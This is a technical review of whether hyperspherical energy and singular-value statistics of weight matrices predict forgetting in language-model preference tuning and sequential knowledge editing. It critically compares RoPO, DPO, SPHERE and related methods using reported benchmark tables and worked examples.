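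Another row's label changed between the versions. The 2024 version lists eight scores for ORPO, with an average of 81.38%, and the 2025 version lists the same scores, rounded to one decimal, for DPOP. ORPO works without a reference model, while DPOP is DPO with a penalty for letting the chosen answer become less likely. At least one label must be wrong, so the row isn't reliable evidence about either method. A correct DPOP row would help to show whether keeping the chosen answers likely prevents forgetting.

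The second retention test has a cleaner baseline. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B first on worked mathematics problems, then on preferences between solutions. They tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics) and on two commonsense tests they had not trained it on.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | ARC (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, before preference tuning | 75.1 | 58.9 | 81.3 |
| DPO | 77.3 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
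| SimPO | 77.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| R-DPO | 75.4 | 54.1 | 79.3 |
| IPO | 76.0 | 58.7 | 81.1 |
| DPO with LoRA | 76.8 | 58.2 | 81.1 |
| RoPO | 77.3 | 58.7 | 81.3 |

RoPO matched DPO at mathematics and lost almost nothing elsewhere. But DPO lost only 1.7 points on ARC and 0.3 on HellaSwag, so there was little forgetting to prevent. RoPO's 0.5-point lead over LoRA on ARC is about six questions, if this is the 1,172-question challenge set usually used in this format.

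### Win rates and diversity

RoPO also learned the preferences well, which matters because a method that learned nothing would retain everything. Yang and colleagues scored each model on MT-Bench's 80 questions by multiplying its win rate against GPT-4 by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to its own. For Mistral-7B, this score was 12.8% after SFT, 14.8% after DPO and 24.0% after RoPO. For Llama-2-13B, the scores were 8.7%, 15.0% and 22.4%.

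The lead over the best competing method is smaller, at 1.9 points for Mistral and 4.0 for Llama-2. With 80 questions, 1.9 points amounts to one or two answers. Yang and colleagues' conference abstract gives larger leads, 6.2 to 7.5 points on MT-Bench and up to 3.27 on AlpacaEval 2, but the tables in the full text support a lead of at most 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The abstract may date from before the strongest competitors joined the comparison. SamPO and LD-DPO, the runners-up on MT-Bench, do not appear in the 2024 version.

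Yang and colleagues measured diversity by the geometric mean of Distinct-1 to Distinct-4. In the 2024 version of their paper, they ran this test on Mistral-7B. Every competing preference-tuning method except IPO reduced diversity, DPO the most, while RoPO raised it above the SFT model's level. In the 2025 version, they repeated the test on Llama-3-8B. Every competitor except IPO again clearly reduced diversity, and none beat RoPO on both diversity and win rate.

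Longer answers lower Distinct-n, which explains part of the gap between DPO and RoPO. On MT-Bench, Mistral's answers averaged 1,591 in length after DPO and 970 after RoPO. Length can't explain RoPO's gain over the SFT model, whose answers were even shorter, averaging 808. That gain is better evidence that RoPO's wording is more varied, though Distinct-n doesn't measure whether the ideas are. As with retention, IPO avoided the loss in Distinct-n without fixing any angles.

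### Other explanations for the retention

RoPO keeps the energy fixed, and models trained with it forget little, but it differs from ordinary DPO in so many other ways that the fixed energy may not contribute to this at all.

IPO trains all the weights and doesn't constrain the angles, yet it scored higher than the starting model on seven of the eight old tasks, compared with six for RoPO. LoRA retained as much as IPO on average. Fixing the angles was therefore not necessary for retention in this experiment. However, nobody measured the energy under IPO and LoRA. It may have barely changed, so keeping that change small could still be what matters.

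Both methods learned the preferences less well than RoPO did, so the best argument for RoPO is that it combines learning with retention. The argument is fair, but the margin is small. WPO, which trains all the weights, came within 0.2 points of RoPO's win rate and lost 0.7 points on the old tasks. The tables give no error bars, and differences this small could easily change with another random seed.

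Having few trainable parameters could also protect a model. RoPO can't alter the feed-forward blocks, so any knowledge stored there is safe whatever happens to the angles in the query and value matrices. LoRA's result fits this explanation. According to the 2024 version, its rank was 16, which gives it about eight times as many trainable parameters per matrix as RoPO but still a tiny share of the model. IPO's result shows that a small parameter count isn't necessary either. Yang and colleagues also don't report how far their rotations turned the weights, which the experiments with image generators suggest could matter more than whether the energy stays constant.

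RoPO also kept the model's outputs closer to the reference model's than DPO did at the usual $\beta = 0.1$. Its KL divergence curves during training resembled those of DPO at $\beta = 0.3$. KL divergence may itself predict forgetting, so the natural comparison is DPO at $\beta = 0.3$, which keeps the outputs close without fixing the angles. Yang and colleagues trained that model and reported its win rates, but left it out of both retention tests.

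In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, a course project at the Korean university KAIST, Won, Kim and Kim (2024) offer an explanation that doesn't involve geometry. They found that, overall, models forgot more when the preferred answers had become less likely. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO at four values of $\beta$ and measured the average percentage drop in accuracy on eight benchmarks, counting gains as zero. On one preference dataset, the drop after one pass through the data was 14.6% at $\beta = 0.2$, 19.3% at 0.1, 22.6% at 0.05 and 23.3% at 0.02.

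They then designed a method to prevent that fall in likelihood. At each step, it computes the direction that makes the preferred answers more likely. If this direction would also make the rejected answers more likely, the method removes the component responsible. The "orthogonal" in its name refers to this projection of gradients, and the weights can change freely. Forgetting fell from 19.3% to 0.16% on one dataset and from 19.5% to 2.6% on another. Chat quality, measured by win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, fell modestly on the first dataset (26.0% against 26.8%) and more on the second (27.1% against 30.5%).

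This method intervenes on the suspected cause, and its effect is much larger than any in the RoPO tables. It still doesn't settle the matter, because training the model to produce good answers is also a form of supervised finetuning, which may protect old abilities for other reasons. And in Yuan's experiment with company filings, performance on the sorting task collapsed even though the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before. The likelihood of chosen answers therefore probably explains only some of the forgetting. Won and colleagues didn't measure angles, so we don't know whether the energy also changed less under their method.

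Their results also show that $\beta$ is a poor measure of damage across studies. After DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, their model lost 19% of its starting accuracy, while Llama lost about 1.4% in the main test of Yang and colleagues. The models, data and benchmarks all differed, so we can't use an energy change that grows as $\beta$ falls to predict how much ability a model will lose.

### Rotating on the other side

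In an experiment in the 2024 version, Yang and colleagues moved the rotation to the other side of the weight matrix, where it mixes the neuron vectors and so generally changes the energy. They kept the number of trainable parameters the same, so this is close to the comparison the causal claim needs, one that isolates the angles by restricting both methods equally.

The length-weighted win rate fell by 2.5 points on average over two models and three benchmarks.

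| Model and benchmark | RoPO (%) | Rotation on the other side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 13.03 | 10.38 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 15.85 | 12.69 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 22.84 | 18.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 11.00 | 9.89 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 18.63 | 15.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 26.20 | 26.11 |

RoPO scores higher in every row, but only barely in the last. There, the altered version's answers were about 6% longer than RoPO's, and the score penalises length. Without that penalty, the altered version would score about 6% higher than RoPO in relative terms.

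These scores measure how well the models learned the preferences. Yang and colleagues did not report how the altered version did on the eight old tasks, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether fixed angles protect knowledge. It is also hard to interpret as evidence about learning, because small changes to what the method can adjust affect these scores a lot even when the energy stays the same. Another variant, which kept RoPO's rotation but did not train the lengths of the neuron vectors, had exactly the same energy as RoPO, yet its win rate fell by 5.4 points on average, more than twice the altered version's drop.

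It is also unclear which method in the experiment preserves the angles between neuron vectors. Under the 2024 version's formula, which lacks the transpose, RoPO mixes the neuron vectors, and the altered version preserves their angles. Under the 2025 formula, RoPO preserves the angles, which is surely what was intended. The code could have followed either formula, and if it followed the earlier one, the experiment favours changing the angles.

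The 2025 version replaces this comparison with one against DoRA, a relative of LoRA that trains the lengths separately and lets the angles change. On MT-Bench, DoRA scored 17.0% with Mistral and 20.7% with Llama-3, while RoPO scored 23.6% and 28.3%. DoRA would also have been a good control for retention, but the retention tables don't include it.

### How far DPO turns the weights

No other group seems to have repeated the energy measurements on models tuned with DPO, but several have measured how much the weights change, and the changes are often tiny.

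In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, less toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter they compared kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, so each turned by less than about 8 degrees.

Lee and colleagues also found out how such a small change could have this effect. Each hidden unit in a feed-forward block has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream. In some units, the second set makes insults and swear words more likely. DPO left these units almost unchanged, but small shifts spread over many layers altered their inputs, so they became active less often. They could make the model toxic again by reactivating these units.

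Here an ability disappeared from the model's behavior while the weights behind it stayed in place. The training targeted toxicity deliberately, whereas forgetting is a side effect, so forgetting may work differently. But if some forgotten abilities are also only bypassed, the angles between the weight vectors that support them may not show any damage.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured a newer model, OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their size, and DPO by less than 0.5%. A neuron vector that moves sideways by 0.5% of its length turns by about 0.3 degrees.

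A turn that small barely changes the energy of a typical layer. Suppose the neuron vectors start out nearly perpendicular, with no common direction, and DPO moves each one by 0.5% of its length in the same new direction. Every cosine between them then rises by 0.005², or 0.000025, and the energy rises by about 0.001%. For comparison, the energy of a random layer with 4,096 neurons is 0.009% above that of a perpendicular one. The change could be larger if the neurons already leaned in the direction of the update, or if some pairs were nearly parallel. Still, a plot with a narrow vertical scale can make a tiny rise in energy after DPO look large.

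*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in released checkpoints, DPO left 76% of the weights unchanged in one 8-billion-parameter model and 88% in a 70-billion-parameter one. For four models tuned with SimPO, the share was between 59% and 79%. SimPO caused far more forgetting than DPO in the main RoPO test, but it does not consistently change more of the weights. This comparison is rough because the models differ.

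Rounding may produce much of this apparent stability. Developers usually store weights with eight significant binary digits, so a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value is lost. When Altaf trained with weights in this format, between 77% and 98% of them never changed, compared with at most 0.001% in a more precise format. For OLMo's DPO stage, 39% of the differences between stored weights are exactly zero, and much of the fine structure in the rest could be rounding error. An energy change computed from such checkpoints could also be partly rounding error.

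There are also theoretical reasons to expect DPO to disturb a model less than SFT does. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the two answers in a pair often share many words, whose effects on the gradient cancel. The loss also gives less and less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, so in their simplified model a small number of hard pairs determines the final update. On two GPT-2 models, they estimated how much training on one kind of preference (helpfulness, say) would shift the model on another (harmlessness). The estimated interference was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for SFT.

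However, small overlap between updates doesn't guarantee retention. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that training models with DPO on one set of preferences after another changed earlier preferences, sometimes for the worse, even though the updates were nearly perpendicular. The angle measurements cover only LoRA's small trainable matrices, and the paper treats them as suggestive.

The most useful experiment for interpreting the energy results is Altaf's control on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Altaf trained one copy with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, and another on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random half, which left no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the first copy favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is chance. But the two weight updates had the same size and almost the same spread of singular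 values. When the comparison took direction into account, two properly trained copies had more similar updates than a properly trained copy and one trained on the scrambled pairs.

So a statistic can change after DPO without reflecting anything the model learned. Altaf did not compute hyperspherical energy, which might behave differently. Until someone runs the same control for it, a rise in energy after DPO could come from the training process itself and be unrelated to preferences or forgetting.

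Altaf also added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the change that real post-training had made to each matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real change produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%. Independent noise gives neurons no common direction and tends to make the singular values of a trained layer more even, so by the second-order formula for the energy, it should leave the energy about the same or lower it slightly. If that is right, the model lost nearly all its mathematical ability without the rise in energy that is supposed to signal such damage.

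## Does energy predict damage when facts are edited one after another?

Liu, Gu and colleagues (not the group that introduced hyperspherical energy) tracked energy and forgetting together during sequential model editing, in which an engineer changes one fact after another in a trained model by calculating new weights. The studies of preference tuning did not track both through a training run. Editing isn't preference tuning, but it provides the most direct comparison so far between energy and a language model's performance.

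### How an edit works

Editing methods treat the down matrix of a feed-forward block as a lookup table. When a model reads "The headquarters of Irish Ferries are in", the hidden units produce a vector $k$, called the key. The matrix turns the key into a value, $v = Wk$, which helps later layers produce the answer. Editing papers write this product without a transpose, so here the neuron vectors are the rows of $W$.

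To make the model answer "Rome", an editing method first uses gradient descent to find a value $v_{\text{new}}$ that produces this answer. It then changes $W$ so that $k$ gives $v_{\text{new}}$, while the outputs for other typical keys change as little as possible. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the standard solution:

$$\Delta W = (v_{\text{new}} - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

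Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Its inverse steers the change away from input directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

For example, suppose $W$ and $C$ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix. An old fact has the key (1, 0), and we want the key (0, 1) to give the value (1, 1). The formula adds 1 to the upper right entry of $W$, so the neuron vectors become (1, 1) and (0, 1). The edit preserves the old fact, whose key still gives (1, 0), but it shrinks the angle between the neuron vectors from 90 to 45 degrees and raises the energy from 1.41 to 2.61.

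The edit does damage a third fact, which has the key (0.8, 0.6). Its value changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.4, 0.6) because its key overlaps with the new one. Such damage can add up over thousands of edits.

### Why the weights grow

The edited matrix also grows, as measured by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that on Llama-3-8B, this norm rose with every edit. It grew to more than ten times its original value under MEMIT, a widely used editing method, and to twice its original value under AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts each change to input directions that old facts barely use. Finetuning a single matrix on new facts also increases the norm, according to *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025).

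Liu, Zhu and colleagues trace the growth to a feedback loop. With $C = I$, each edit changes the squared norm by exactly

$$\|W_n\|^2-\|W_{n-1}\|^2=\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

In the example, the new value has squared length 2 and the old one 1, so the squared norm rises from 2 to 3. In real models, both old and new values get longer as the matrix's norm grows, but the new ones lengthen faster. Each edit therefore increases the norm by a roughly constant percentage, so the norm grows exponentially. If the squared norm grew by 0.1% per edit, the norm itself would be about 12 times as large after 5,000 edits.

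Under MEMIT, the logarithm of the weight norm grew almost linearly on Llama-3 and on GPT-J, an older model, and editing success fell as the norm rose. Weight norm, rather than energy, may therefore explain the damage.

Energy and vector length are also hard to separate, because a single-fact edit adds a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k$, to every neuron vector. Suppose 4,096 perpendicular neuron vectors of equal length each gain a component of that length along one new direction, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. Each vector becomes 41% longer, and the energy rises by about 11.5%. Thousands of edits with different keys would spread the change over more directions, but energy could still rise along with the damage even if excessive length caused all of it.

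### Energy and accuracy over 5,000 edits

Liu, Gu and colleagues made 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with each of six methods, in batches of 100. The facts came from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. They compared the energy with three scores. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer, generalisation is how often it does so when the question is rephrased, and specificity is its accuracy on unrelated questions. They found a strong Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, between the energy and these scores. Editing failures coincided with large swings in energy.

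A strong correlation is expected here even if energy has nothing to do with the damage. When accuracy falls steadily over a run, any quantity that rises steadily, such as the weight norm or the number of edits, has a Spearman correlation of −1 with it.

The paper compares changes from one batch to the next, which is a better test. If energy rises and accuracy falls at constant rates, the changes are the same in every batch and the shared trend disappears. Any remaining correlation must come from batches in which both changed by more or less than usual.

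Correlating the changes doesn't work for exponential growth, though. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 has changes of 1, 2 and 4, and one that goes 1, 3, 9, 27 has changes of 2, 6 and 18. The changes have the same ranking, so their Spearman correlation is 1, although the two quantities may be unrelated. Since the weight norm grows almost exponentially under MEMIT, this probably affects at least some of the runs.

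The size of the update can also make changes in energy and accuracy correlate, because a batch that requires a large change to the weights will tend to move both a lot. Methods that make large updates will also show large changes in both, so pooling the six methods could produce a correlation that none of them shows alone. A convincing analysis would compare batches with equally large updates within each method. An even better one would test whether a jump in energy predicts a loss of accuracy in the *next* batch.

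The paper reports a positive correlation between batch-to-batch changes in energy and accuracy, while a poster by Liu, Gu and colleagues describes the relationship between energy and editing performance as negative. Both results can hold if the paper compares the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction, and the poster compares levels. If the paper uses signed changes instead, the positive correlation would mean that accuracy tends to rise when energy rises, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

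### What the theorem proves

Liu, Gu and colleagues also offer a proof that changes in energy set a lower bound on the degradation of pretrained knowledge. They measure the disturbance to a layer's outputs by adding up the squared changes over a set of inputs $k_i$:

$$\Delta V=\sum_i\|\Delta W\,k_i\|^2 .$$

They then show that

$$|\Delta \mathrm{HE}|\le K\sqrt{\Delta V},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \Delta V\ge\Big(\frac{\Delta \mathrm{HE}}{K}\Big)^2 .$$

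The constant $K$ depends only on the weights before the edit. When a neuron vector moves slightly, its distance to every other neuron vector changes by at most the length of the move, so the change in energy is at most proportional to the lengths of the moves.

The theorem therefore rules out a large change in energy without some change in the layer's outputs. It does not limit the disturbance when energy stays constant, which is the case that matters most for retention. If $\Delta\mathrm{HE}$ is zero, the lower bound on the disturbance is also zero, and a rotation can ruin a layer without changing its energy.

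The disturbance in the theorem also covers more than damage to old knowledge. The proof assumes that the inputs are the standard basis vectors, (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, so the squared changes in output add up to the squared Frobenius norm of $\Delta W$. The theorem therefore amounts to the statement that energy can't change unless the weights do. A successful edit has to change the output for its own key, and the disturbance includes this intended change.

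The bound can fail when applied only to old facts. In the two-neuron example, the edit raised the energy by 85% but did not change the output for the old key (1, 0). A much smaller edit of the same kind would also change the energy and leave that fact intact.

The claim about old facts could hold if their keys are assumed to cover every input direction with at least some minimum strength. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) makes such an assumption in its analysis of weight growth. The squared disturbance to old facts is then at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the update. But this multiple is small if old facts barely use some directions, and AlphaEdit relies on such directions existing.

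Two further assumptions separate the theorem from the experiment. First, the proof uses the raw neuron vectors and the inverse *squared* distance between them. If every neuron vector doubles in length and the angles stay the same, hyperspherical energy doesn't change, but the theorem's version falls to a quarter of its value. This difference matters a great deal when editing makes a matrix ten times as large. It is easy to fix, because a similar bound holds for unit-length vectors if we measure each neuron's move relative to its length.

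Second, the proof treats the update as small. That may be reasonable for one early batch, but not for the total change by the time a model collapses.

Even the repaired bound is very loose. Suppose 4,096 perpendicular neuron vectors each move by 1% of their length in the same new direction. The energy rises by about 0.005%. Given this rise, the bound implies only that the vectors moved by at least 0.0035% of their length on average, which is about 1/280 of the actual movement. The disturbance is a squared quantity, so the bound underestimates it by a factor of about 80,000.

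### Keeping edits away from the main directions

The method that Liu, Gu and colleagues built on this idea, SPHERE, changes an update after another editing method has calculated it. It first finds the input directions along which the neuron vectors have the largest components. These principal directions form the columns of a matrix $U$, and SPHERE takes enough of them to account for half of the total squared length. It then weakens the part of the update that lies along them:

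$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\Delta W\,(I-\alpha\,UU^\top).$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 0.5 when SPHERE is added to AlphaEdit and 0.8 with other methods. If the only principal direction is (1, 0) and an edit would move a neuron vector by (3, 4), SPHERE with $\alpha=0.5$ moves it by (1.5, 4) instead.

The argument that this stabilises the energy again depends on the size of the update. Liu, Gu and colleagues prove that the projection can't lengthen an update, and a shorter update has a smaller maximum effect on the energy. In the example, the projection shortens the update from 5 to 4.27. Multiplying the original update by 0.854 would shorten it just as much and reduce the maximum effect equally, without protecting any direction. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer the projection to making smaller changes, although the projection may well work better in practice.

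The main experiments added SPHERE to AlphaEdit and made 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and 5,000 to Qwen2.5-7B. Edits from CounterFact, the second dataset, replace true facts with false ones, and its specificity test checks whether the model's answers about similar subjects stay the same.

| Model and dataset | Efficacy, AlphaEdit (%) | Efficacy, SPHERE (%) | Specificity, unedited (%) | Specificity, AlphaEdit (%) | Specificity, SPHERE (%) |
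|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 86.6 | 90.0 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 45.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 4.4 | 52.9 | 18.1 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE | 42.0 | 70.0 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 43.9 | 60.8 | 15.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Liu, Gu and colleagues report an average gain of 16.41% over the best baseline. This figure matches SPHERE's gain over AlphaEdit in percentage points, averaged over efficacy, generalisation and specificity on both models and both datasets. The average gain is 12.6 points when SPHERE is compared with the best competitor on each individual score. PRUNE, which limits how sensitive the edited matrix is to small changes in its input, had better specificity than SPHERE on Qwen with both datasets.

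These are still large gains, and SPHERE also helped when added to other methods. After 3,000 edits on Llama, it improved their efficacy by 49%, generalisation by 43% and specificity by 24% in relative terms. The poster gives lower figures of 43%, 36% and 21%.

The specificity scores, which show accuracy on similar facts, are the closest to a measure of retention, and they are the best evidence against relying on angles. After 15,000 CounterFact edits with SPHERE, the cosines between Llama's neuron vectors were still close to their original distribution, but specificity had fallen from 18.1% to 5.0%.

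General abilities held up much better. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested school mathematics, logical inference between sentences, and two kinds of question answering. With SPHERE, Llama kept its original performance on all four after 15,000 edits, while every score fell towards zero with the competing methods.

The inference test has only two possible answers, so a score near zero is far below what guessing would achieve. The models had apparently stopped giving usable answers. When asked to continue a sentence about Irish Ferries, the model edited with MEMIT produced a string of unrelated word fragments, and the one edited with AlphaEdit mostly listed cities.

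This limits what the editing results can tell us about preference tuning, where a model may keep one ability and lose another. If every ability fails together, energy can at most show that the model is breaking, not which abilities will survive. DPO also changes the weights far less than these long runs of edits, so a relationship between energy and accuracy during a collapse may not hold for such small changes.

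### Stabilising the model in other ways

If norm growth causes the collapse, controlling the norm should prevent it, even if nothing holds the angles fixed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this with a one-line change called Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS). Before each edit, NAS rescales $v_{\text{new}}$ to the typical norm of such values in the unedited model. This breaks the feedback loop but keeps the direction of $v_{\text{new}}$, so the edit still points the model towards the new answer.

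They made 19,086 edits to Llama-3-8B from ZsRE, one at a time. Efficacy was 93.2% with NAS, compared with 22.3% for AlphaEdit and 1.0% for MEMIT. Specificity was 32.2%, almost the same as the unedited model's 32.1%. On CounterFact, specificity still fell from 89.8% to 60.4%, so controlling the norm did not protect everything either. (The CounterFact scores are not comparable with those for SPHERE, which come from a stricter test.)

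NAS is good evidence that norm growth contributes to the collapse, because it changes only the length of the values. It doesn't rule out energy as an explanation, since shorter updates also turn the neuron vectors less and may have kept the energy steadier too. SPHERE, in turn, doesn't rule out norm growth, because it shortens updates while protecting directions. Recording both the norm and the energy under both methods would help separate the two explanations, as would comparing SPHERE with an equally short update that keeps its original direction.

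Theory gives some reason to think that SPHERE alone doesn't remove the feedback. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives upper bounds on norm growth for three types of editing method. Adding a correction that never enlarges an update, such as SPHERE's projection, leaves the growth rate of each bound unchanged. The actual growth could still be slower, since an upper bound only limits how large the norm can get.

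*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) proposes MOSE, which multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) instead of adding an update. In one comparison, its scores on ZsRE after 4,000 edits were between 0.89 and 1.00 for both models. This multiplication keeps the norm and the singular values fixed, whether or not it also fixes the angles, so MOSE's success can't simply be credited to energy.

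Some researchers doubt that editing needs geometric protection. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* argues that editing stays stable when a method properly accounts for the constraints that earlier edits impose, and reports that many common regularisers are then unnecessary. If so, a rise in energy could be a symptom of edits overwriting one another.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that methods that survive long runs of edits also share a way of normalising the gradients used to find new values, with a mean and variance that they update throughout the run. Removing this step caused immediate collapse. With it, early edits could even make later ones more successful. Such runs would be a good place to test energy again, because the number of edits keeps rising while performance need not fall. If energy still followed accuracy there, a shared trend would be a much less likely explanation.

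## Do singular values and singular vectors track forgetting better?

Unlike hyperspherical energy, singular values and singular vectors together describe a weight matrix completely. Any change finetuning makes to a matrix $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ must therefore change its singular values (the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$), its singular vectors (the columns of $U$ and $V$), or both.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 free numbers. The singular values account for 4,096 of them, or 0.02%, and the singular vectors account for the rest. There is little reason to expect forgetting to show up mainly in the singular values.

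### Singular values after post-training

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared four base models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with two descendants each. One descendant was instruction-tuned. The other, from DeepSeek, learned to reason by imitating a larger model's long worked solutions. For every weight matrix, they divided each of the descendant's singular values by the base model's singular value of the same rank. The table gives the average ratio over the largest 90% of singular values.

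| Base model | Descendant | Query matrices | Attention output matrices | Down matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reasoning | 0.97 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 0.98 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
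| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning | 0.99 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

The ratios behind each average are almost equal, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 across all layers, so post-training mostly multiplies each matrix by one number, which changes neither the angles nor the energy. The ratio varies more between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which share an architecture but not their pretraining data. For their query matrices, it averages 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The factor of 0.9 in the two Qwen mathematics models could come from weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight by the same small percentage at each step.

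The attention output matrices of the reasoning models are the exception. He and Cao suggest that the larger singular values in these matrices concentrate the model's confidence on a few words and so encourage longer reasoning. But all four reasoning models come from one developer, so the factor of about 1.4 may reflect that developer's training method.

To test whether the remaining differences matter, He and Cao replaced each tuned model's singular values with those of its base model, multiplied by one rounded factor per type of matrix, and kept the tuned singular vectors. The instruction-tuned 1.5B model then scored 85.6% on school mathematics (GSM8K), up from 85.1%. Its score fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and from 30.4% to 26.0% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). When it was given the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B instead, it scored zero on every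 benchmark.

They describe performance before and after the replacement as nearly identical. That is a bit generous, since a four-point loss is larger than Llama's loss from DPO in the main RoPO test. But the replacement didn't consistently raise or lower scores. The instruction-tuned 7B model gained three points on MATH-500, and the 1.5B reasoning model gained almost seven on GSM8K. Some of the GSM8K gain may be an artefact of the 1,024-token limit on answers, because the altered model wrote shorter ones.

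He and Cao did not measure forgetting. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, did, with a card game in which a model must combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. During supervised finetuning, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. The test of broader ability counted them as 11, 12 and 13. For an 11-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined until checkpoint 1,100, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. (Part of what the model lost was ability it had gained earlier in the same training, so this is forgetting in a slightly loose sense.)

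They then put the singular values from the peak checkpoint back into the final model. Accuracy hardly changed under either rule. The singular values had moved by at most 0.005 during finetuning, although the models forgot a good deal.

A statistic that stays almost the same after every kind of post-training, whether or not the model forgot anything, cannot be used to detect forgetting. Singular values might still be informative for methods that change them substantially, such as LoRA.

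### Why the singular vectors turn together

The other main finding of He and Cao concerns the singular vectors. These do rotate during post-training, and the rotation is nearly the same on both sides of the matrix:

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx \alpha\,(UQ)\,\Sigma\,(VQ)^\top .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the common scale factor and $Q$ is the shared rotation. They found the pattern after instruction tuning, after training on reasoning, and in three models trained with reinforcement learning. They call it a fundamental law of post-training and conjecture that forgetting occurs when new training overwrites the structure that the shared rotation preserves.

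There is a less exciting explanation. Almost any small change to a large matrix will have both properties, including random noise. Take a matrix with two nearly equal singular values and change one entry by 0.01:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values go from 1 and 0.99 to 1.002 and 0.988. The singular vectors turn by 22.4 degrees on one side and 22.6 degrees on the other, in the same direction.

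The general rule comes from perturbation theory. Write the weight change in terms of the old singular vectors, as $A = U^\top \Delta W\, V$, and let $X_{ij}$ and $Y_{ij}$ be the amounts by which the $j$-th singular vector turns towards the $i$-th on the two sides. For small changes,

$$X_{ij}+Y_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}+A_{ji}}{\sigma_j-\sigma_i},\qquad X_{ij}-Y_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}-A_{ji}}{\sigma_j+\sigma_i}.$$

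The part of the rotation that the left and right singular vectors share is divided by the gap between two singular values, while the part that differs between them is divided by the sum. For singular values of 1 and 0.99, the gap is 199 times smaller than the sum. A large matrix has thousands of singular values in a narrow range, so the shared rotation dominates regardless of what caused the change. Comparing against random noise would show how much of the pattern is specific to training.

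The same calculation explains an experiment in which He and Cao restored the attention matrices' original singular vectors on one side only, and accuracy fell to zero on every test. When they applied the rotation measured on the other side, the instruction-tuned 1.5B model recovered to 84.5% on GSM8K. They take this as evidence that the shared rotation encodes what the model learned. But in the two-by-two example, pairing the new vectors on one side with the old ones on the other gives off-diagonal entries of about 0.38, although "training" changed a single entry by 0.01. A mismatch this large would ruin a layer whether or not the original change had taught the model anything.

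The example also shows that how far a single singular vector rotates is a poor measure of damage. When two singular values are nearly equal, only the plane spanned by their vectors is well determined, and a tiny change to the matrix can rotate the vectors a long way within it. It is safer to measure how far the subspace spanned by a group of leading singular vectors has rotated, particularly if there is a clear gap between their singular values and the rest.

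### Fixed energy, very different losses

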